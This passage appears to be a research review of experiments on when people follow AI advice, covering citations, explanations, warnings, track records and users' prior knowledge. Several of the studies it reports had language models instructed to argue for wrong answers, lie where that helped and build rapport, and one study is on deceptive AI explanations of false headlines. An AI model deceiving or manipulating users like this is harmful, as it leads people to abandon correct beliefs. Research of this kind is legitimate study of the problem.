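Adding the explanation raises people's accuracy by 6.5 points when the model is right and lowers it by 8.7 points when the model is wrong. If the model is right a fraction a of the time, the gain and loss balance when 6.5a = 8.7(1 − a), which gives a = 8.7/15.2, or about 57%. When the model is right more often than that, people reach more correct answers if they also see the explanation.

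Most products aim for accuracy far above 57%. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the formulas give 74.2% correct answers with the explanation and 69.2% without it. Over 1,000 questions, the explanation would lead people to accept about 59 more right answers and 9 more wrong ones. A company that judges its product by overall accuracy would keep the explanation, even though it would make users more likely to accept the model's errors. Users would probably want to keep it too, since participants rated the justification for right answers at 5.99 with both the explanation and links, and 4.45 with links alone.

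Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of error does. At 90% accuracy, links alone are better only if following a wrong answer does at least 6.7 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A ratio that high is unlikely for a question about a film but could easily hold for one about a dangerous drug interaction. At 99% accuracy, the ratio would have to be about 74.

The 57% figure is rough because the gain of 6.5 points and the loss of 8.7 are each only about two standard errors from zero, and because the calculation assumes that people would respond to a reliable model as they did to Theta. They might respond differently to a model they know is right nine times in ten, since they would have good reason to defer to it. Accuracy also has to be judged on the kind of question being asked. A model that is right 95% of the time overall may fall below the break-even point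 on obscure questions, where an explanation would then do more harm than good.

### Passages instead of links

If most people won't open a link, an obvious remedy is to show the relevant text on the screen. An early fact-checking study by Si and colleagues compared retrieved passages with explanations from a language model. It found that the explanations increased reliance on wrong answers, though it had only 16 participants per condition.

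Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, made a similar comparison with newer tools. Participants checked details that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, using either the whole article, the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the AI's answer, or an explanation from a language model. About 30% of the details were wrong. For example, one article reported that feeding predators elsewhere had reduced attacks on the nests of the capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53% to 22%, but the false version reported a 35% rise in breeding success.

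Both shorter formats saved time. People judged the answers about as accurately with the three paragraphs as with the full article, but with the explanation they accepted more answers and missed more errors. There was preliminary evidence that explanations were more harmful when the answer was complex, and Irons and colleagues suggest that the full article may still be best in those cases.

The researchers in this study asked the model to justify whichever answer they gave it. It sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong instead, and they kept those explanations in. The condition therefore resembles a chatbot defending its own mistake fairly well. The participants were less typical of chatbot users, because their only task was to look for errors. The study shows that a short passage is good enough for people who are already checking, but it can't show that a passage would lead anyone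 to start checking.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that opened a small window showing the steps and results of the data analysis behind a claim. In one crowdsourced experiment, people rated correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. In another, they rated incorrect claims as less accurate with the citations than with no explanation or with the program code. The code also contained the analysis but was presumably harder to read. The ratings don't show which claims people would have acted on, but Kim and colleagues found the same pattern for adoption, with citations increasing it for correct claims and reducing it for incorrect ones.

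### Experiments that measure trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask ten questions of their choice. ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some groups got citations from a web search for the text of the answer, and others got random citations taken from earlier participants' questions.

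Average trust was 7.73 with no citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so most of the increase came with the first citation. According to the abstract, trust rose even when the citations were random, but the evidence for this is thin. In the statistical model, citations added 0.39 points to trust and randomness subtracted 0.27, which puts random citations 0.13 points above none. That is little more than one standard error, even if we treat the ten ratings from each person as independent. The only direct comparison was between answers with random citations that participants had checked and answers without citations, and the difference was not significant (7.55 against 7.73).

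Random citations may well still raise trust, because participants rarely checked them. Participants saw only a number in brackets and had to move the mouse over it to see the web address, which they did for fewer than one in ten of the answers with citations. For the other answers, they could not tell a random citation from a relevant one, so both should have had the same effect. The 0.27-point penalty for random citations is therefore probably mostly a chance difference between groups of people. If it had come entirely from the few answers that people checked, ratings of those answers would have had to fall by more than 2.5 points, but they were only about 0.6 points below the average for answers with citations.

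Participants who checked citations also gave lower trust ratings, but this doesn't show that checking lowered their trust. Ding and colleagues had predicted the link because they expected people to check what they already distrust. After participants uncovered a random citation, their trust in the next few answers didn't fall significantly.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 people in the United States. Participants read Google's AI-generated answers to nine queries on subjects like gun control and vaccines, and rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. Reference links raised the average of these ratings by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. The links also made participants slightly more willing to share the answers with a friend.

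To test the claim that links raise trust even when they are incorrect or invented, Li and Aral replaced one link in an answer and left the others unchanged. The new link was broken on five of the seven topics and led to an irrelevant page on the other two. Trust fell by a negligible 0.02 points. The altered answer is a fair imitation of a real one with one bad reference, but readers could notice the fault only if they tried that link. The experiment doesn't show how people respond when all the links are bad or when they have opened a bad one.

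In a more worrying case, which came up by accident, Google's answer on how governments fight inflation recommended higher spending and lower taxes. Those are remedies for deflation, and the article it cited was about fighting deflation. Inflation was one of only three topics on which links alone significantly raised trust. So at least once, readers seem to have trusted an error more because of a citation that should have exposed it. With only one such result in nine topics, this is more an example than evidence of a general pattern. Links had no significant effect on trust in the other answer with a known error, which was about vaccines.

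Interviews and observation suggest how this happens. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, in a web browser. Citations made answers seem more trustworthy to participants, who often felt no need to check them.

### How trust can rise while people follow fewer errors

Kim and colleagues found the seemingly conflicting effects on trust and adoption in the same participants. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links raised the average rating of its justification from 2.81 to 3.90 and people's confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43. Yet they adopted the wrong answer 10 percentage points less often.

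This is possible because links can raise a person's rating of an answer without changing their choice. Participants adopted 78% of the wrong answers even without links. Someone who would have adopted a wrong answer anyway may rate it higher after seeing three respectable links, but they still adopt it. A smaller number of people open a link, find the mistake and switch. The average rating therefore mostly reflects how the links looked to people who didn't read them, while the change in adoption depends on the few who switched. People who switch may also feel very confident in their corrected answer, so higher confidence doesn't have to mean more trust in the model.

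Ratings of Theta's justification fit this account. People who opened links rated its justification for wrong answers at 4.08, compared with 4.87 among people who had links but opened none. For right answers the difference was much smaller (5.04 against 5.29).

Trust can also fall without reliance falling, as it did in *PaperTrail*. One explanation the paper offers is that people trusted the display itself, which offset their suspicion of the model.

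Another reason for the apparent conflict is that neither Ding and colleagues nor Li and Aral set out to compare right answers with wrong ones. If most of the answers were right, a small rise in trust may have been justified. Their results show that links make answers look more credible before anyone has read the sources. Links can lead people to follow fewer errors only if some people open them and find something that exposes the mistake. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the linked pages were mostly accurate. Useless links would only make answers look more credible, and Kim and colleagues warn that such links could do harm.

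### Citations that don't match the answer

Testing that warning requires an experiment that pairs both right and wrong answers with both matching and mismatched citations, then counts which answers people adopt. Sohn, Hong and Park used almost exactly this design in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, but with only six participants. Half of their trivia questions had wrong answers, and each answer had a button that opened either a supporting page or an unrelated one.

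People who opened the source adopted 58% of the answers with a matching citation and 16% of those with a mismatched one. Combined with the overall adoption rates, these figures imply that people who did not open the source adopted 62% of the answers with matching citations and 99% of those with mismatched ones. They had no way of knowing which citations matched, so the apparent good judgment of people who opened the source is hard to reconcile with the rest of the results.

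Sohn and colleagues also didn't report adoption separately for right and wrong answers. Half of the answers in the study were right, and a mismatched citation doesn't make an answer wrong. Without that breakdown, even a larger sample couldn't separate protection against wrong answers from general distrust.

### Marking what is uncertain

Some of the answers in that pilot began with "I'm not sure". Participants opened the source in 70% of cases when they saw these words and in 30% when they didn't. This result would be valuable if a larger experiment confirmed it, because so few people in the other experiments checked anything. The effect on adoption is much less clear. The phrase lowered adoption by 6.6 percentage points with matching citations and by 10 points with mismatched ones, but with 60 cases in each condition, these are drops of only about four and six answers.

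Li and Aral tested colour highlighting modelled on a feature of Google's chatbot. Statements were highlighted in green if a search had found similar content, and in orange if it had found conflicting content or none. The highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, a larger effect than links had. People also spent about five seconds less on each answer, so the colours don't seem to have made them read more carefully.

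Li and Aral conclude that displaying certainty reduces trust whether the certainty is high or low, but their design doesn't support the claim about high certainty, because participants never saw green marks (high certainty) without orange ones (low certainty). Trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both colours. If people saw these two versions about equally often, this difference would account for the whole average fall in trust. Some loss of trust was also appropriate, because Li and Aral had put the orange marks on claims for which they had found conflicting evidence.

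An experiment summarised in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) tested both right and wrong advice. It gave 400 people logic problems from the American law school admission test and asked them to estimate numbers from images. Highlighting words with high model uncertainty, showing a permanent disclaimer, and only implying the answer each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions. But these measures generally didn't improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice.

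## Controlled experiments on the adviser's track record and on warnings

The people who read Theta's answers never learned which answers were right, so they could not judge Theta by its track record. In four preregistered experiments, Jones and colleagues controlled how often an adviser was right over several conversations and showed some participants the correct answer after each one. Participants who saw the correct answers became harder to mislead if the adviser had always been wrong and easier to mislead if it had always been right. Without this feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference.

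### Five conversations with one adviser

In Experiment 1, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions, half of them about physics, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the water level in a pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. It falls, because the rock displaces its own weight in water while in the canoe but only its own volume once it sinks. Only 19% of students in a preliminary study got this right, and the average across all questions was 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

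Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the student instructions called only "an advisor". The conversations averaged 1.2 minutes and six messages. The model was told to persuade the student of an assigned answer, building rapport and lying where that helped.

For the first four conversations, the researchers chose questions the student had felt surest about, two answered correctly and two incorrectly. The model disagreed with the student on two of them, which were the student's wrong answers if the model was always right and the student's correct answers if it was always wrong. Students who saw the correct answers could therefore learn quickly whether to believe the model or themselves when they disagreed.

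The fifth conversation tested what the students had learned. In it, the model always argued against the student's first answer. In Experiments 1 and 2, the researchers chose a question the student felt unsure about, so some students would have switched anyway. The baseline chance of switching without persuasion was (1 − c)/2, where c is the student's confidence, so a student who was 20% confident would have had a 40% chance.

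The table shows how many people ended the fifth conversation with the adviser's answer.

| Experiment and adviser | Person's first answer | Correct answers shown? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | Sure and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
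| 3: GPT-4.5 | Sure and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3: One-line hint | Sure and right | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| 3: One-line hint | Sure and right | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |
| 4: GPT-5 | Sure, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: Another person | Sure, right or wrong | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

### Errors that people could see

Experiment 2 put another 128 students through the same procedure without feedback. The adviser persuaded about nine in ten of them in the fifth conversation, whatever its record. With feedback, in Experiment 1, the share persuaded ranged from 95% after a perfect record to 61% after four errors. The gap between the always-right and always-wrong advisers was significantly larger with feedback.

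Feedback took effect over several conversations. On questions where the student and the always-wrong adviser disagreed, students adopted its answer 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. For the always-right adviser, the rate rose from 80% to 95%. The rate for the always-wrong adviser went back up in the fifth conversation, probably because students were much less sure of their own answer there.

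Even after learning that the adviser had been wrong four times in a row, 61% of students followed it on a question they were unsure about, significantly more than the baseline predicts. Yet they afterwards rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at an average of only 2.5 out of 7.

They also couldn't tell why the adviser was so often wrong, and rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). The model had been instructed to argue for wrong answers. Someone who mistakes deception for honest error might avoid the adviser on one subject but keep trusting it on others.

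### A perfect record before a false answer

In Experiment 3, each of 420 students had a fifth conversation about the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so anyone it persuaded gave up a right answer they had felt sure of. The chance baseline was only about 3%. The researchers also assigned feedback at random, which ruled out timing as the explanation for the difference between Experiments 1 and 2.

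Among students who talked with the model and received feedback, 67% gave way to the adviser that had always been right and 21% to the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Among students whose adviser had always been right, 67% of those who were shown this adopted its false answer, compared with 38% of those who weren't. Among students whose adviser had always been wrong, the figures were 21% and 48%. Averaged over the two records, 44% adopted the false answer with feedback and 43% without it, so feedback didn't make these students harder to mislead overall. It led them to follow the adviser more when its record was good and less when its record was bad, which helped them only when the record was bad. Jones and colleagues didn't separately test the difference between 38% and 67%, but with about 50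 students in each group, it is about three times its standard error.

The students who deferred to the always-right adviser had good reason to. They had just seen it answer all four questions correctly, and had found that two of their own four answers were wrong even though they had felt sure of them.

People who check a good chatbot's answers will often be in the same position. If an adviser is right with probability a and its errors are independent, the chance that a given error directly follows four right answers is a⁴. This is 66% for an adviser that is right 90% of the time and 96% for one that is right 99% of the time, so most of a good adviser's errors come just after it has given people reason to trust it.

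A perfect record may not add much trust, however, because people trust the adviser so much from the start. In Experiment 4, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation, before it had any record. After four right answers it persuaded 90%, which was not a significant increase. That comparison slightly understates the effect of the record, because about 80% of the advice in the first conversations was right, compared with half in the fifth. When Jones and colleagues later limited the first conversations to ones where the advice was equally likely to be right or wrong, the rise was from 74% to 90%, just large enough to be significant.

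The 90% also includes a lot of false advice. If about half of that group heard false advice in the fifth conversation, at least 80% of those who heard it must have accepted it, even if everyone who heard correct advice accepted it.

### Whether a bad record protects selectively

Experiment 3 can't show whether a bad record also discourages people from following correct advice, because the advice in the fifth conversation was always wrong. In Experiment 1, that advice was correct for about half of the students, and the published percentages and group sizes make it possible to work out how each half responded.

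| Adviser's earlier record, with feedback | Right advice adopted (calculated) | Wrong advice adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 94% | 96% |
| Right half the time | 87% | 71% |
| Always wrong | 40–50% | about 75% (calculated) |

Compared with a perfect record, a record of exposed errors lowered the adoption of wrong advice by about 20 points and the adoption of right advice by at least 44. Selective protection would have lowered the adoption of wrong advice more. Each figure is based on only 15 to 24 people, and the difference between the two drops is not statistically significant. For change in confidence, the difference is in the same direction and just significant (p = .042).

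Students who had seen the adviser fail four times out of four were reasonable to reject what it told them next, because they couldn't know that the researchers would now make it right for half of the students. But the result does show a weakness of track records as protection, since people can't tell from a record which of an adviser's answers to accept.

In the table, the adviser that had been right half the time comes closest to protecting people selectively. Adoption of wrong advice was 25 points lower than with a perfect record, while adoption of right advice was 7 points lower. Perhaps a record that gives no clear guidance makes people think about each argument. Jones and colleagues had predicted something like this, but the difference could be due to chance.

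### Learning about an adviser without feedback

Students who received no feedback did resist some of the false advice. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, when they disagreed with the adviser, they adopted 83% of its answers if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. Afterwards, they also rated how often the adviser had been wrong lower for the always-right adviser (3.0 out of 7) than for the always-wrong one (4.0). Yet in the fifth conversation they followed both equally.

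Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. The questions also differed, in that the early conversations were about answers the students felt confident in. When Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments, true claims were clearly more persuasive than false ones only among confident people.

Older experiments with human advisers, which Jones and colleagues summarise, were more encouraging. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked people to guess the years of historical events, such as the signing of the US Constitution, and gave them an adviser's estimate with a range around it. Participants adapted to the quality of the advice without learning the correct dates. Anyone with a rough idea of the period can see that 1450 is a bad guess for the Constitution, and a range from 1100 to 2020 makes the adviser's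 ignorance obvious. An adviser can't be so wildly wrong on a two-option question, and a fluent model can give plausible reasons for either option.

Pescetelli and Yeung also found that people could learn about an adviser without feedback, mainly from how confidently the adviser agreed with them. Jones and colleagues deliberately removed this cue. Half of the students' first answers in the early conversations were wrong, and the adviser agreed with half of them regardless of its track record, so the students could learn very little from agreement alone.

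Participants therefore failed to learn in Experiments 2 and 3 partly because of how the experiments were designed. People who ask a chatbot about something they know fairly well may catch enough absurd answers to become wary of it. The results apply better to subjects on which people are often wrong and every answer sounds plausible.

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) studied a longer run of advice without feedback. They asked 410 US adults 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After answering, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The choices they saw actually came from earlier participants and were right 62.5% of the time, about as often as participants' first answers (62.7%).

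People switched in 58% of disagreements, and their accuracy hardly changed (63.1%). These averages imply that they switched about 60% of the time when the adviser was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong. The experiment had no better or worse adviser for comparison, so it can't show how much people learned over the 40 questions. It does show that people often defer to an adviser labelled ChatGPT even when it is no more accurate than they are and gives no reasons.

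### One-line hints

Some students in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line message from "the LLM Assistant" naming one answer as correct, with no reasons and no chance to reply. In the fifth trial, where the message was always false, 17% of these students adopted its answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation.

Comparing conversations with bare hints helps test why a good track record affects whether people adopt advice. A good record might build a relationship, which would need conversation, or people might learn that the adviser's answers are a reliable cue, which they could also do from hints alone. With feedback, a perfect record raised adoption by 46 points over a bad one in conversation and by 19 points for hints. These effects did not differ significantly in the statistical test, which compares odds rather than points, so Jones and colleagues lean towards the simpler explanation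 that people learn a cue.

That conclusion depends partly on the scale used to measure the effect. In percentage points, the effect was more than twice as large in conversation, and for change in confidence the contrast was just significant (p = .049). Conversation may well make a good record more valuable, but the experiment was probably too small to show whether it does.

Conversation may also have helped the model keep some influence after its errors were exposed. After four exposed errors, only 6% of students followed a hint, but in conversation the model persuaded 21% to abandon a correct answer they had been almost certain of. That rate is about seven times the baseline, although the difference is not significant by the paper's test (p = .067).

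### Human advisers

For Experiment 4, the researchers recruited adults online, 263 of whom received advice. Each recipient discussed questions they felt sure about with either GPT-5 or another participant. Like GPT-5, the human advisers had to argue for an assigned answer. All recipients also received feedback.

GPT-5 was more persuasive than the human advisers. Across all five conversations, including those where the adviser agreed with the person, people ended with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and with the human adviser's answer 65%. GPT-5 also gained more from a good record. In the fifth conversation, it persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

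This doesn't mean that people trust language models more than human experts. The human advisers were strangers with no special knowledge, and about half the time they had to argue against their own initial answer. Their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Even when their assigned answer was right, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5.

People may be right to give little credit to an adviser who reaches the right answer through an argument like that. They estimated that human and model advisers who were always right had made errors about equally often, but rated the models as more reliable (5.4 against 4.3 out of 7). This suggests that people judge an adviser's record partly by the explanations that came with it.

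In the fifth conversation, people adopted 65% of right advice and 33% of wrong advice from humans, whose arguments were weaker, compared with 78% and 63% from GPT-5. Human advisers persuaded people least often (26%) when they argued for a wrong answer after choosing the right one themselves, perhaps because they found it hard to defend something they didn't believe. The gap between how often people adopted right and wrong advice was not significantly larger for humans than for GPT-5, so this is only a hint that people can judge human advisers better.

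### How far the results apply

The finding that people don't learn without feedback rests entirely on students at one American university, because everyone who received advice in the online experiment also received feedback. Participants earned nothing extra for right answers, so they may have thought less carefully than they would about money or their health. The adviser's track record consisted of four short conversations in one session, whereas many people use the same chatbot for months. The feedback was also immediate and beyond dispute. In ordinary life, people may find out much later that advice was bad, or never be sure that it caused a bad outcome.

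The advisers were also instructed never to change sides, whereas a chatbot that makes an unintentional mistake may back down when the user objects. They abandoned their answer in only 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a false one. The rate was 54% when GPT-4.5 had to argue that a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half of its ten-day size on day 5 rather than day 9. The comparisons between groups are therefore likely to apply more widely than the adoption rates.

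The instructions in Experiments 1 and 2 also warned students that the adviser "may not always be correct" and asked them to think critically. Every group received this warning, so the experiments can't show whether it had any effect. Even with the warning, about nine in ten students in Experiment 2 followed an adviser that had been wrong every time.

### Warnings that the adviser makes mistakes

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short case descriptions, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, the screen showed an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other was correct. One group saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information, and the other group saw no warning.

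Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. The paper's title is more definite than this result allows, because the trial can't rule out that the warning halved the rate of changes or doubled it. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is 0.46 to 2.59, which corresponds to a rate of about 8% to 32% with the warning if the rate without it is 15.3%.

Kıyak and colleagues propose that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could not lower their trust further. That is possible, since the students moved towards its advice only half as much as people typically do in studies of advice. But they had no reason to move far anyway, because the researchers had written each case to fit both diagnoses.

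The same ambiguity means that the trial can't show whether the warning was selective. When both diagnoses are defensible, students make no error by either accepting or rejecting the advice. The warning may have affected how students responded. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned group explained why they disagreed with the advice, compared with 51% of the others, but this difference was not quite significant either.

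The experiment with law-school logic problems is more informative on this point, because people in it received both right and wrong advice. Its permanent disclaimer generally didn't improve appropriate reliance, as one would expect, since the same notice on every answer can't help people tell wrong answers from right ones.

### Warnings that the adviser is biased

A warning can have a clear effect if it gives people a reason to think that the adviser is against them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested this with 2,144 people in the United States who each held at least one common misconception about economics, such as that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen, or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant discussed one of their misconceptions with GPT-4.1 over three rounds. The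 researchers instructed the model to persuade participants of the consensus among academic economists without inventing evidence or deceiving them.

Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen and another read a general notice that AI systems may be biased. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. One of these two also saw true facts and a real photograph connecting Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with that party. For example, Republicans read about his donation to help re-elect Joe Biden, and Democrats read about his donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

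Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the stronger partisan warning, it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% reduction in persuasion (95% interval 16% to 40%). The shorter partisan warning reduced persuasion by 23%. Both had a significantly larger effect than the general notice, so the political content evidently mattered. The warnings also made complete changes of mind less common. Among people who had agreed strongly with a misconception, 34% of those who saw no warning dropped it after the conversation, compared with 22% of those who saw the stronger partisan warning.

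The model in this experiment argued only for the expert consensus. If that consensus is right, the warnings led people to reject good advice and keep more of their misconceptions. The experiment did not test whether the same warnings would protect people when the model argued for something false.

The result is still relevant to misleading advice, because it shows that information can put people on guard even when it has little to do with whether a particular answer is true. Altman's donations, for example, are weak evidence about whether tax cuts pay for themselves. Anyone could use the same information to try to discredit a correct answer.

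DiGiuseppe and Robison also had a language model compare pairs of conversation transcripts and judge which participant argued more and which was more dismissive. People who had seen the stronger warning wrote and argued more, and showed little sign of having simply stopped listening. Arguing back could help against a false claim if it led the adviser to contradict itself, as the sourdough question sometimes did with GPT-4.5. It is unknown whether warned people would resist false claims more than true ones, because DiGiuseppe and Robison never had their adviser defend a false one.

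## Evidence on what the user already knows

To argue against a false claim, people usually have to rely on what they already know. But "prior knowledge" can mean having the right answer, being confident, having expertise or knowing how language models fail, and each of these may protect people to a different degree. For example, if people are asked whether water speeds up when it enters a narrower pipe, which it does, one person may only have guessed the right answer, while another may feel certain, whether they are right or wrong. Someone with expertise in physics may never have thought about pipes, and someone who knows no physics may be well aware that chatbots can argue fluently for false statements.

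### Right answers and confidence

The best evidence on prior knowledge concerns whether people's first answers were right and how confident they were, because Jones and colleagues recorded both before every conversation. From their four experiments, they pooled the 677 conversations in which a language model disagreed with the person's first answer and the model's track record gave no clue to whether its current answer was true. The model persuaded 81% of people when it argued for the right answer and 71% when it argued for the wrong one.

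This truth advantage depended heavily on how sure people were of their first answer. The table shows the share of people who would change their answer, as predicted by the researchers' statistical model.

| Person's first answer | Adviser argues for | Persuaded if 50% confident | Persuaded if 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The wrong answer | 82% | 60% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 83% | 77% |

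When people are 50% confident in their own answer, the truth advantage is about 1 point, so they follow the adviser almost equally often whether it is right or wrong. At 90% confidence, the advantage is 17 points, because adoption of wrong advice is 22 points lower and adoption of right advice is only 6 points lower. This protection is selective but weak, since even at 90% confidence, six in ten people who had the right answer would give it up.

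The analysis was exploratory, and researchers cannot randomly assign confidence. Most of the unsure answers came from the last conversations of the first two experiments, while nearly all first conversations were about answers people felt sure of. Confidence was therefore partly confounded with the choice of question and the stage of the session. Still, the same pattern appeared within first conversations alone and, less clearly, within last ones (p = .083).

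A bigger problem is that users know how sure they are but not whether they are right. In these experiments, people gave 21% of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. Suppose an adviser contradicted 100 such answers, 55 right and 45 wrong. At the table's rates for 90% confidence, people would give up 33 right answers and correct about 35 wrong ones. They would end with about 57 right answers, only two more than if they had ignored the adviser.

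Jones and colleagues chose questions that people often get wrong, so confidence is probably a better guide in ordinary life than it was on those questions. But people tend to consult a chatbot when they are unsure, and the experiments showed almost no truth advantage for unsure people.

### Why confidence mainly helps people who are right

People held on to right answers more firmly than wrong ones only when they could discuss the reasons. In the third experiment, some students saw one-line hints and never learned the correct answers. In the first four trials, they adopted 25% of the right hints that contradicted them and 32% of the wrong ones, which is roughly what we would expect if confidence only made people stubborn, protecting wrong answers as much as right ones. Students who had a conversation instead adopted 81% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones.

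A likely explanation is that people who are confident and right often have reasons that hold up when challenged. Someone who says that the large nuts end up on top in a shaken container may have seen it happen many times. Confident wrong answers more often rest on an intuition that a good explanation can correct. In the sourdough question, for instance, someone might halve the ten days and answer day 5, but they have little reason to keep that answer once they are shown that the last doubling happened between day 9 and day 10.

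False answers were also harder for the model to defend. It made false statements in 94% of the conversations where its answer was false, compared with 7% where its answer was true, so a knowledgeable person had more chances to catch one. It also sometimes gave up when defending a false answer, but did so in only one of 1,467 conversations when defending a true one. Giving up doesn't explain the effect of confidence, because it happened in only 12 of the 677 pooled conversations, and excluding those strengthened the link between confidence and the truth advantage.

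The argument for a false claim can sound better than the argument for the truth. For example, advisers found it harder to defend the fact that the repeating decimal 0.999… exactly equals 1 than the false claim that it doesn't.

The advantage also may not come from the truth itself. The true answers were generally the ones the model would have given if asked neutrally, so it may argue better for its usual answer. When a chatbot makes a genuine mistake, the false answer is its usual answer, and the advantage of true answers might disappear. Results from the human advisers in the fourth experiment are some evidence against this explanation. They argued for true answers about as successfully when they had first got the question wrong (57%) as when they had got it right (55%).

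### Willingness to think

Some people enjoy effortful thinking more than others, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. In the first three experiments, students filled in a questionnaire on ten traits thought to affect how easily people are persuaded. Of these, need for cognition had the clearest link with resistance. Students adopted the adviser's answer 3.9 percentage points less often for each standard deviation higher they scored on it.

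The effect is small and falls just short of significance after correction for testing ten traits (p = .054), although the effect on confidence survives the correction (p = .009). Students filled in the questionnaire after the conversations, so having just changed their minds several times could have affected how they described themselves. The analysis also averages over true and false advice, so it can't show whether students who like to think are better at spotting false arguments or just harder to persuade of anything.

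Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, measured a related ability with the cognitive reflection test, which uses puzzles with a tempting wrong answer to see whether people stop and reconsider. The 1,192 American participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw an AI's verdict and could change their rating. Half saw only the verdict, and the others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model. About half of the verdicts were wrong.

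One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation said this was true because the organisation was launching a bus tour to publicise its "Abortion Without Apology" campaign.

Wrong verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding deceptive explanations increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. People with higher reflection scores were not significantly less affected, with or without explanations. The reflection test had only three puzzles, so it may have missed a modest benefit. Reflection might also not help much with news because thinking harder, though enough to solve the sourdough question, won't show whether an organisation has announced an event.

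The claim in the paper's title is less well supported. Danry and colleagues found that ratings moved further after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. But if people's first ratings already leaned towards the truth, they had more room to move towards a deceptive verdict than towards an honest one. That could explain the difference even if both kinds of explanation were equally convincing.

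Thinking might still help when the flaw is in the explanation itself. Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically invalid when its verdict would not follow even if the explanation were true. The bus tour looks like an example, since a real tour for one campaign wouldn't show that the organisation had announced an event with a different name. People believed false headlines less when the explanation was invalid than when it was valid, by 0.35 points (p = .02). This evidence is weaker than the large number of ratings suggests, because there were only 28 headlines, each with one deceptive explanation, and the analysis treated every rating as independent. The result does fit Kim and colleagues' finding that self-contradictory explanations were less persuasive.

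### Expertise in the subject

Danry and colleagues also asked participants how much they knew about each topic. When the AI was honest and gave no explanation, people who claimed more knowledge believed true headlines more and false ones less. When it gave a wrong verdict without an explanation, self-rated knowledge made no significant difference. When it gave a deceptive explanation, people who claimed more knowledge believed false headlines slightly more (0.18 points per standard deviation, p = .02).

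The paper suggests that these people were overconfident. Another explanation is possible, because participants rated their knowledge after rating the headline. If they had also just read a paragraph about the subject, a convincing explanation could have made them feel better informed and more inclined to believe the headline. Either way, the rating measures how knowledgeable people feel rather than what they know.

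The trivia part of the experiment depends on the researchers having their own facts right, and the paper mislabels one of its sample items. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so anyone who knew this and accepted the explanation would have counted as misled. The findings on knowledge come from the headlines, so this item doesn't affect them.

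Jones and colleagues asked participants to rate their expertise in physics, logic and probability. Those who rated themselves higher were no harder to persuade. In probability, they were slightly easier to persuade (p = .036), but this was one of several tests and may well be due to chance.

This was a weak test of expertise. Most participants were psychology students, and only 3% of ratings were "advanced". Higher ratings went with more accurate first answers, but the published coefficient implies a gain of less than 2 percentage points per unit of expertise. Expertise that barely helped people answer the questions was unlikely to help them resist false arguments about those questions.

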